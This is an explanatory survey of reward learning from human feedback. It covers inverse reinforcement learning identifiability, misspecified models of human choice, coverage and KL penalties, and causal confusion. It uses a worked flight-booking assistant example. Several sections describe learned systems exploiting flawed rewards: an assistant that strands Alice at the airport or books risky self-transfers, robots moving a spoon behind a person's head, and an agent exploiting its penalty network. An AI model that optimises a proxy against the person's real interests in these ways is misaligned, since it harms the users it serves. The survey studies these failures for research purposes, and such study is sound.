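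The theorem covers any kind of data one could calculate from the average long-run value of each action, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. It doesn't cover comparisons of what actually happened. If Alice compared trips after taking them, she would soon reveal that she dislikes diversions.

This ambiguity also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, there is nothing to divide among outcomes, so the ambiguity disappears. But restricting rewards this way means assuming that a diversion matters to Alice only through the state it leaves her in. Skalse and colleagues point out that one can usually rewrite a task in this form by adding states, but that a learner may have no data about those states.

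The result is a worst case. It proves that an absurd reward function fits the data, not that a learner would choose it. A prior that gives a very low probability to Alice enjoying diversions would protect her.

### Watching in more than one environment

Changed conditions can also resolve ambiguity if the learner sees how the person responds to them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who receives a small bonus for varying her choices, so that she sometimes takes every action but takes better ones more often. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*, the reward functions that explain her behaviour are exactly those of the form

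$$R(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here λ sets the size of the bonus for variety, T gives the probability of each next state, and *v* can be any function that assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. Her behaviour is compatible with every choice of *v*.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 degrees of freedom remain. If *v* is zero everywhere, the reward for an action depends only on how often the expert takes it, so on this explanation she values her behavior for its own sake.

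Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment usually removes this freedom. If two experts share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how the reward can stay ambiguous when they don't. Shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second may produce the same alternative reward. Behaviour in both environments then fits the alternative as well as it fits the true reward.

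The flight through the hub shows how a second discount factor helps. Suppose another traveller shares Alice's true reward, R, but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8. For him the route through the hub is worth −49 + 0.8 × (−60) = −97, which is 3 more than the direct flight. Under R' he would still prefer the direct flight, which would be worth −110 compared with −112 for the hub, so his choice of the hub rules out R'.

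If both travellers choose with some randomness, the frequencies of their choices reveal that the direct flight is better by 3 for Alice and worse by 3 for him. The difference of 6 must equal the change in discount factor, 0.1, times the cost of the second leg, so that cost is 60. Only an amount added to both flights from home remains unknown, and it can't affect any choice. (This leftover means that the example narrowly misses Cao and colleagues' condition, because no flight leads back home.)

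The calculation divides by 0.1, so it multiplies any error in the measured difference by ten. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it would multiply the error by a hundred. Cao and colleagues make the general point that two nearly identical environments can identify the reward in theory but give a very unreliable estimate in practice.

A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. As it approaches, future rewards matter less, so behaviour changes even though the rewards stay the same. Suppose the outcome of each action is certain, the expert can stay where she starts and can reach every other state within *d* steps, and the learner already knows the value of each final state. Then the expert's behaviour over a horizon of *d* + 1 steps is enough to identify, up to a constant, a reward that doesn't change over time.

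When rewards depend on the next state, two environments may be too few. If a flight can only arrive or divert, there are two unknowns, and Alice's winter bookings supply the second equation needed to solve for them. A flight with ten possible outcomes would need at least ten different sets of odds. An assistant could look for informative environments instead of waiting for the weather to change the odds.

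### People whose preferences change with time

These results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Evidence from behavioural science suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is a constant. Someone who discounts this way can reverse a decision merely because time has passed.

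*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start, because −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

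What she does next depends on how she handles the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy the membership.

Suppose the learner knows exactly how the person discounts and which of these types she is, allowing for some randomness in her choices. Skalse and Abate prove that it still can't work out what would be best for her under exponential discounting. In nearly every environment where the process is sure to end, for each reward function there is another that produces identical behaviour but has a different optimal policy. The proof excludes the case where the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is one half here, but some environments have the same problem even then. So an assistant meant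 to plan consistently for someone whose own plans are inconsistent may never learn what to do by watching her in one environment.

### Values or mistakes?

A learner rarely knows how a person's values lead to her actions. If Alice buys a gym membership and never goes, she may want to exercise and keep failing, or she may only like owning the membership. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether behaviour alone could settle such questions.

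They describe a person with a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces her actual policy. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output whatever she does. If the learner can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

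Watching Alice in more environments doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what she would do in every situation. Cao and colleagues can use a second environment to narrow down the reward because they assume they know how the expert plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong pairs of planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the two together.

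| How Alice plans | What she values | What an assistant that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| She acts as she does whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what she does | Whatever she would have done |
| She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not doing what she does | Anything except what she would have done |
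| She plans as she really does, but aims at the opposite of her reward | The opposite of what she really values | Whatever is worst for her |

If a pair fits Alice's behaviour, running its planner on its reward function generates that behaviour. So no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for her behaviour alone. The pairs in the first three rows need only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum length. The pair in the last row is about as complex as the true pair, since it only adds two minus signs.

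Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the first three. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planning would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about which choices are rational, so a description of Alice's behaviour alone can't show which of her choices are.

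This part of the argument is open to dispute, and it depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has a very short program, but only by already knowing the pair. The result about opposite values is harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on how complex the true pair is.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would seriously believe Alice is skilfully pursuing the opposite of what she wants, and they take this as a clue. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often match. Since behaviour can't settle these questions, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

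One such assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which rules out the pair with opposite values. This assumption is too strong, because people make systematic mistakes, and a learner that relies on it would treat those mistakes as evidence of what they want. A weaker option, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising, is to start with a planner that is nearly Boltzmann-rational and let it adapt to the person's behaviour.

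Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help too. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. The call is the same either way, so only her reasoning distinguishes the two motives. If she is judging her chances from the cards, which favour her, she is probably after the money. If she is judging them from Bob's confidence, which suggests that he has an even better hand, she is probably trying to lose. One can read such reasoning from a program if one knows what its variables stand for, but reading it from a brain is much harder.

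Alice could also say which it was. But speaking is another kind of behaviour, so her answer helps only if the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is modest but not always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

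## What happens when people do not give feedback in the way the learner assumes?

The order of options can also change which one people choose. Suppose a booking site shows Alice two flights at the same fare, and she prefers flight A, which leaves in the daytime, to flight B, which leaves overnight. But the site always lists B first and she is often in a hurry, so she picks B 60% of the time.

Her assistant doesn't allow for her haste. It considers two hypotheses, "prefers A" and "prefers B", and each predicts that she will pick her favourite 70% of the time. Each choice of B multiplies the odds that she prefers B by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each choice of A divides them by the same number. In 50 choices she picks B about 30 times and A about 20, so the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis go from even to

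$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}800$$

to 1. After 100 choices they are about 23 million to 1.

### Closest in prediction, not in values

The assistant is following Bayes' rule correctly, but neither hypothesis describes how Alice chooses. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that in such cases, under certain conditions, the posterior still narrows to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a very general class of models that these are the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that produces the data.

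For Alice's choices, the divergence is 0.023 for "prefers B" and 0.192 for "prefers A". The difference, about 0.17, is the average amount that each choice adds to the log odds of the wrong hypothesis. The divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts her choices, so the hypothesis that predicts them best can still be wrong about what she wants. (These results describe data that arrive independently. A learner that picks its own questions also affects which hypothesis fits best.)

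Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may never settle on one. If Alice had exactly a 50% chance of picking each flight, the two hypotheses would fit equally well, and the log odds would wander like the winnings of someone betting on a fair coin. After 100 choices, her counts for the two flights would typically differ by about 8, which gives odds of nearly 900 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. So the assistant would keep becoming confident in one hypothesis and then switching to the other.

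Bayes' rule won't reveal the problem, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. The assistant would have to check separately whether its preferred hypothesis fits the data. "Prefers B" predicts 35 choices of B in 50, and 30 or fewer would occur about 8% of the time, so a count of 30 is only weak evidence of a poor fit. In 500 choices, 300 or fewer would have a probability of roughly one in a million, but by then the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis would be above 10³⁶ to 1. Even then, the assistant would know only that its model was wrong somewhere. It might decide that Alice makes more mistakes than it thought and picks her favourite 60% of the time, which would fit the data perfectly but leave it with the wrong favourite.

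### Changing the order

A better remedy is to list the flights in random order. Suppose that Alice would pick A 70% of the time if position had no effect, and that being listed first adds a fixed amount to a flight's log odds of being picked. If she picks B 60% of the time when B is first, she picks A 89% of the time when A is first. In 50 choices, half in each order, she picks A about 32 times and B about 18. The same assistant, which still does not account for position, now reaches odds of about 140,000 to 1 in favour of the right hypothesis.

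An assistant that also estimated the strength of her preference would underestimate it, because she picks A only 65% of the time overall. To correct this, it needs to include position in its model. The log odds of her picking A are 2.10 when A is first and −0.41 when it is second. Their average is 0.85, which corresponds to picking A 70% of the time, and half their difference, 1.25, is the effect of position.

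Including position in the model isn't enough if B always comes first. The assistant could learn only that the effect of position exceeds her preference for A by 0.41. She might like A and have a strong habit of picking the first flight, or she might slightly prefer B and have no such habit. Adding position replaces the misspecification with an identifiability problem, which is an improvement because the assistant now has reason to stay unsure.

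### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Many wrong assumptions about people do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which ones are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. The learner assumes one rule for how a person's reward function produces her behaviour, but she follows another. The learner settles on a reward function that would produce her actual behaviour under the assumed rule. They ask whether this function must have the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it must rank all policies in the same order.

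| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking is ambiguous even without errors |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| The person gets a bonus for varying her choices | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong size of bonus |

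A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality can be quite wrong about how people choose and still find the optimal policies. Alice could be careless about small decisions and careful about large ones, or the reverse, as long as her most frequent choice is the best one. Her haste violates this condition, because she most often chooses the worse flight when B comes first.

None of these learners can safely be wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead. The less patient traveller, for example, has a discount factor of 0.8 and prefers the hub route to the direct flight by 3. Suppose his assistant knows what the direct flight and the first leg are worth to him, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To explain his choices, it has to value the second leg at about −53 instead of −60. As long as it books the same routes for him using the same discount factor, the two errors cancel.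 But if he were at the hub and could finish the journey on a train worth −56 to him, the assistant would put him on the plane, even though he prefers the train.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small error in the discount factor can lead to a large error about rewards. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two that rank all policies alike, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. They consider a distance of 0.5 very large, but no smaller limit on the error about rewards can be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities.

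Potential shaping helps to explain why. Shaping Alice's reward function with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't affect her behaviour, however large the potentials are. But if we evaluate the shaped rewards with a discount factor of 0.89, the potentials no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder of 0.01 times the next state's potential. If the potentials are in the millions, the remainder is in the tens of thousands, which is far larger than any reward Alice assigns to stopovers. The guarantee fails partly because the learner's hypothesis space includes enormous rewards that cancel only at the right discount factor. A prior that makes such rewards improbable would remove these cases.

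Skalse and Abate similarly show that a tiny deviation in behaviour can lead to a large error about values, under any rule where slightly different rewards produce slightly different behaviour. However, their proof depends on people who hardly care what happens. If Alice picked A over B 50.1% of the time, a tiny bias could reverse her apparent preference. Skalse and Abate expect such preferences to be unlikely, and a nearly indifferent person loses very little if the learner gets her favourite wrong.

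### When a better model of people helps

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a worst case. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal. They prove that for any finite set of demonstrations and any model of how people behave, there could be a demonstrator who almost matches the model in every situation, and for whom every demonstrated action was the most likely one, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

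The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If the data show someone pressing the pedal 41.3% of the way down, this demonstrator has a sharp peak at 41.3% and behaves much as the model predicts at 41.2% and 41.4%. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because someone would have to tailor the bias to the data.

Their main result rules out such peaks. Let θ* stand for the parameters of the true reward function and θ̃ for those that the learner infers. Then, on average over the data sets the person might produce,

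$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times D$$

where *D* is the average divergence between her real behaviour and the learner's model of it, in the situations she actually meets. The constant *c* comes from the assumption that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers one option, making it more rewarding never makes her switch to the other. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the assumption, but it held for many of the biases they tried.

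Alice's haste meets this rough condition, yet her assistant got her favourite wrong. This is consistent with the bound, because her choices are far from the assistant's model (*D* is 0.192) and the bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. A weaker position effect would have done less harm. If position had added less than 0.85 to the log odds, she would have picked A most often even when B came first.

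Hong and colleagues also prove that a wrong discount factor causes at most a proportional error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a limited size and that the true reward is identifiable, which rules out the enormous cancelling rewards. Their guarantee can also be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it guarantees only that *D* is at most 3.6. For comparison, if someone always makes the same choice and the learner models her as tossing a coin, *D* is 0.69.

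In their experiments the errors stayed modest. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid with lava, a goal of unknown value, and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance, and others were too impatient. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew no faster than the divergence between the people and the learner's model.

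Another experiment used data from ten real people playing the game Lunar Lander. The learner had to infer where each player wanted to land. The players didn't compensate properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumes they are skilled could easily mistake the crash site for the target. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players. As they mixed more of this policy into the learner's model of the players, the learner's error about the target fell.

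This result is encouraging, but it comes from a somewhat easy case, since each step moved the model straight towards the right answer. A psychologist who improves a model of Alice may instead correct one bias and leave in place another that used to offset it.

### Comparing fragments by what comes next

RLHF learners usually assume that when people compare two fragments of behaviour, they prefer the one that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people care about how good the decisions were. On this view, they compare the fragments by regret. If the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a fragment is

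$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big(\text{reward collected}+V(\text{end})\big)$$

where *V* is the total reward one could still get from a state by acting optimally.

One of their examples involves two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it scrapes the wall but narrowly avoids a crash. The numbers below are invented.

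| Clip | Value at the start | Reward collected | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip collects more reward, but most people would probably prefer the second because of what would happen next. A learner that assumes people are adding up the rewards within each clip would wrongly conclude that scraping a wall is better than speeding towards one.

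Knox and colleagues asked people to compare fragments from a grid-based task. Their regret model predicted the comparisons better than the usual model, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies.

They also prove that unlimited comparisons are enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies if people compare fragments by regret, but may not be if people compare them by reward collected. One reason is that the fragments are of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which fragment collects more. The constant does matter if the task can take a varying number of steps. If the true reward is −1 per step and the learner's reward function adds 2 to every step, the best plan changes from finishing as soon as possible to never finishing.

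The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in fields they don't know well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design influences which they do. So a developer might be able to reduce the mismatch by changing the question people are asked instead of the model. The two models agree if outcomes are certain and both fragments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Comparing two complete answers to the same prompt comes close to this if the conversation stops there.

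### Stuck at the airport

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how much harm a learner can do by mistaking anticipation for reward in an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". We can think of the states as Alice being at home, at the airport and on holiday. Home is worth 0. The airport is a means to an end and is worth −1. The holiday is the end itself and is worth a large amount, *M*.

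Suppose a holiday is worth 20. Each day that Alice is at home and her assistant chooses "move", she has a 1 in 15 chance of getting to the airport. Choosing "move" at the airport takes her on a one-day holiday, after which she goes home. If the assistant always chooses "move", a full cycle takes 17 days on average, 15 of them at home, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 1.12 a day, the best possible average.

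The value of a state includes the rewards Alice can expect later. If we set the value of being at home to zero, being at the airport has a value of 16.8 and being on holiday 18.9, so reaching the airport is already a large gain for her. Suppose she compares single steps by their reward plus the value of the state they lead to, while the learner assumes that she compares them by reward alone. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function, apart from a constant.

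An assistant that maximises this function gets 16.8 a day by keeping Alice at the airport. Sending her on trips would give it only (16.8 + 18.9)/17, or 2.1 a day. So it leaves her at the airport for ever, where she gets −1 a day, the worst average possible in this environment.

The learner can keep Alice at the airport even if it only partly confuses reward and value. With these numbers, a mixture of 87% reward and 13% value is enough. If a holiday is worth 1,000 and the daily chance of leaving home is 1 in 1,000, a mixture with 0.2% value is enough.

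Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it does no harm because it subtracts each state's potential on the next step. Under shaping, staying at the airport therefore earns nothing extra. Here, the assistant receives the value of the airport again every day it stays there.

Alice in this example is quite like the people Knox and colleagues describe. If two fragments start in the same state and outcomes are certain, the one with less regret is the one with the higher sum of reward and final value. So the behaviour that lets a learner with the right model find the optimal policies can lead a learner with the wrong model to the worst policy.

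The result requires an environment with a high-reward state that the agent can't visit often and a low-reward but high-value state where it can stay. The paper proves its theorem only for the three-state example and predicts that the confusion between reward and value will be less clear-cut with real reward functions. It doesn't establish how common such environments are.

### When feedback misleads only in some cases

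Feedback may be reliable in most situations and misleading in a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, an unreviewed working paper, tries to calculate how many questions a learner would need in such a case. He imagines two possible worlds whose reward functions differ only in certain "hard" situations. His result has three parameters:

- α is the fraction of situations that are hard.
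- ε is how far the answers in hard situations lean one way, so that the probability of a given answer is ½ + ε or ½ − ε.
- γ (unrelated to the discount factor) is how much reward the learner loses by following the best policy for the wrong world.

After *n* questions, the learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

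where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. If 1% of situations are hard and ε is 0.1, this comes to about 11% of γ after 1,000 questions and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", but the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, so it describes slow learning instead of lock-in.

Gaikwad then gives the learner a "calibration oracle", which indicates whether a situation is hard. The learner asks questions only in hard situations and follows the majority answer. It needs about 230 answers to bring the expected loss down to 1% of γ, and it has to look through about 23,000 situations to find enough hard ones.

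However, the proof assumes that people's answers in hard situations differ between the two worlds, while the paper's own description of the feedback implies that they don't. In that description, an answer in a hard situation favours the truly better option with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the better option is also different in the two worlds, so the probability of choosing a given option is the same in both. With ε at 0.1, people pick the same option 60% of the time in both worlds, although it is the better option only in the first.

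If we take the description literally, the learner is in the same position as Alice's assistant when B always comes first. It couldn't tell the two worlds apart however many answers it got. The oracle wouldn't help, because it shows where the answers are biased but not whether the bias favours the better option.

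## What goes wrong when feedback covers only some situations or some people?

Even if Alice answers every question truthfully and her assistant models her correctly, the feedback may contain little about the situations the assistant ends up in. Coverage is the extent to which feedback includes the situations a learner will later face or bring about. If a kind of flight is rare in the feedback and stays rare in use, a mistake about it does little harm on average. But an assistant that books the flights also determines how often each kind comes up, so a kind that was rare in the feedback can become common in use.

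Suppose the assistant learns from 1,000 ratings of flights that all cost the same. Only one rating is for a self-transfer, where the two flights are on separate tickets and Alice has to buy a new second ticket if the first flight is late. The numbers are invented.

| Flight | Share of ratings | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, daytime | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, overnight | 25% | −3 | −3 |
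| One stop, daytime | 14.9% | −5 | −5 |
| Self-transfer | 0.1% | −40 | 10 |

The learned reward is wrong only about self-transfers, perhaps because the one Alice rated happened to go well. Averaged over the ratings, the error is 0.1% of 50, or 5 cents. But self-transfers have the highest learned reward, so the assistant books one every time, and Alice loses 40 on each trip.

This is not just bad luck. When a learner picks the highest-scoring option out of many, it tends to pick one that it overrates.

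### When a small error is enough

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on how badly a reward model can misjudge a policy:

$$|\text{learned value}-\text{true value}|\;\le\;C\times E$$

Here *E* is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training data, and *C* measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from those data. If an option makes up a fraction *p* of the data and the policy chooses it a fraction *q* of the time, *C*² is the sum of *q*²/*p* over all options. *C* is 1 when the policy chooses each option as often as it appears in the data.

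For the policy that always books self-transfers, *C* is √(1/0.001), or about 32. *E* is √(0.001 × 50²), or about 1.58. Their product is 50, which is exactly how much the assistant overrates the policy. If self-transfers had never appeared in the ratings, *C* would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

The bound on the value of a single policy also implies a bound on regret. The assistant chooses the policy with the highest learned value. Its regret is therefore at most the amount by which it overrates its own choice plus the amount by which it underrates the best policy. If every option makes up at least a share *p* of the data, neither amount can exceed *E*/√*p*, so the regret is at most 2*E*/√*p*.

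A low training error limits regret if the feedback covers every option well. But if some options make up only 0.1% of the feedback, *E* must be below 1.6 cents to guarantee a regret of less than a dollar.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers who use RLHF usually maximise the learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Under this objective, the best policy's probability for each output is the reference policy's probability times exp(learned reward/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that average error is the wrong way to judge a reward model, because the exponential gives the most weight to outputs with high learned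 rewards.

If the reference policy books flights in the same proportions as the ratings, the penalty has these effects:

| Penalty strength τ | Share of self-transfers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0.1% | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.9% | −1.2 |
| 2 | 18% | −7.6 |
| 1 | 97% | −38.9 |

A strong penalty leaves Alice slightly better off than no training, but a weak one leaves her much worse off. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward also rose and then fell during training. The right strength depends on how wrong the reward model is about rare outputs, which the developers don't know.

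A penalty for departing from the original model may fail at any strength if very large errors in the learned reward are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty works when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the original model.

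The KL divergence grows slowly as outputs become rarer, which helps explain this. If a policy always produces an output to which the reference policy gives probability *p*, its divergence is ln(1/*p*), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million output and only 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion output. If errors grow much faster than this as outputs become rarer, the penalty is too small to offset them. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

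*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different penalty, based on the χ² divergence, which equals *C*² − 1. For the same two outputs, this divergence is about a million and a billion, so it discourages rare behaviour far more strongly than the usual penalty does. The paper also applies the penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits. The usual penalty compares only the choices made in each state, and a small change in those choices can lead a policy to quite different states.

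Their theory covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour but lead to worse results than that behaviour when optimised. Alice's learned reward is one such proxy, since its correlation with her true reward across the ratings is 0.73, yet it favours the worst flight. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. They found that penalties on the states and actions visited improved true reward in RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation.

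Another approach is to correct the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't help with outputs unlike anything in the data, so developers would need to gather new comparisons for those during training.

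### Assuming the worst about rare options

Alice's assistant could also have trusted its single rating of a self-transfer less. Suppose it subtracts a margin from the score of each kind of flight, equal to 30 divided by the square root of the number of ratings for that kind. The direct daytime flight, with 600 ratings, drops from 0 to −1.2. The self-transfer drops from 10 to −20, and the assistant books the daytime flight.

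Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of pessimism can work where maximum likelihood fails. Maximum likelihood, the usual method in RLHF, picks the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable. In an example with four actions, a learner that acts on that reward function loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons.

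This is consistent with the fact that maximum-likelihood estimates converge, because Zhu and colleagues measure convergence in a way that gives little weight to differences the data rarely test. The example works because the data cover some action too poorly at every sample size. If comparisons linking all four actions kept arriving at a fixed rate, the learner would eventually rank them correctly.

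*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulations that train a policy on logged data without learning a reward function. One method's regret stayed at about 0.0015 even with a million samples, because shifting probability towards actions absent from the data did not change its training loss. A small adjustment in favour of the observed actions corrected this, but too large an adjustment made the policy little better than a copy of the behaviour in the data.

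Pessimism protects Alice from the assistant's worst mistakes, but it can also lock in a milder one. It requires data that cover the best policy well, though they need not cover all the bad ones. If self-transfers were the best option for Alice, an assistant with only one rating of them would still avoid them. If it received ratings only for flights it booked, it would never find out that they were best.

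The margin is also hard to calculate for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for leaving familiar behaviour, like those used in RLHF, are a rough substitute.

### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how large the gap can be between a reward model's accuracy and the behaviour it produces. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the reward models were small networks with two hidden layers.

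| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful robots than for the successful ones, so the robots' training wasn't at fault. In the feeding task, most movements in the data approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but past the mouth the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

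Test accuracy was a poor warning sign because the test comparisons came from the same kinds of movements as the training data. Some reward models with 99.5% test accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. In the itch-scratching task, more data and larger networks didn't solve the problem, but giving the reward model an extra input that indicated a successful scratch helped a great deal.

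Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for leaving the training data, but this made performance even worse. A second network estimated the penalty, and the robot learned to exploit that network as well. Laidlaw and colleagues later got good results with a penalty estimated in a similar way, so the failure may be due to Tien and colleagues' implementation.

### A coin at the end of the level

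Poor coverage can cause trouble even when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

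The training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", and the agent learned to go right, which was apparently easier. An agent that goes right still picks up many coins on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

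Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. This greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and doing so in more levels improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere.

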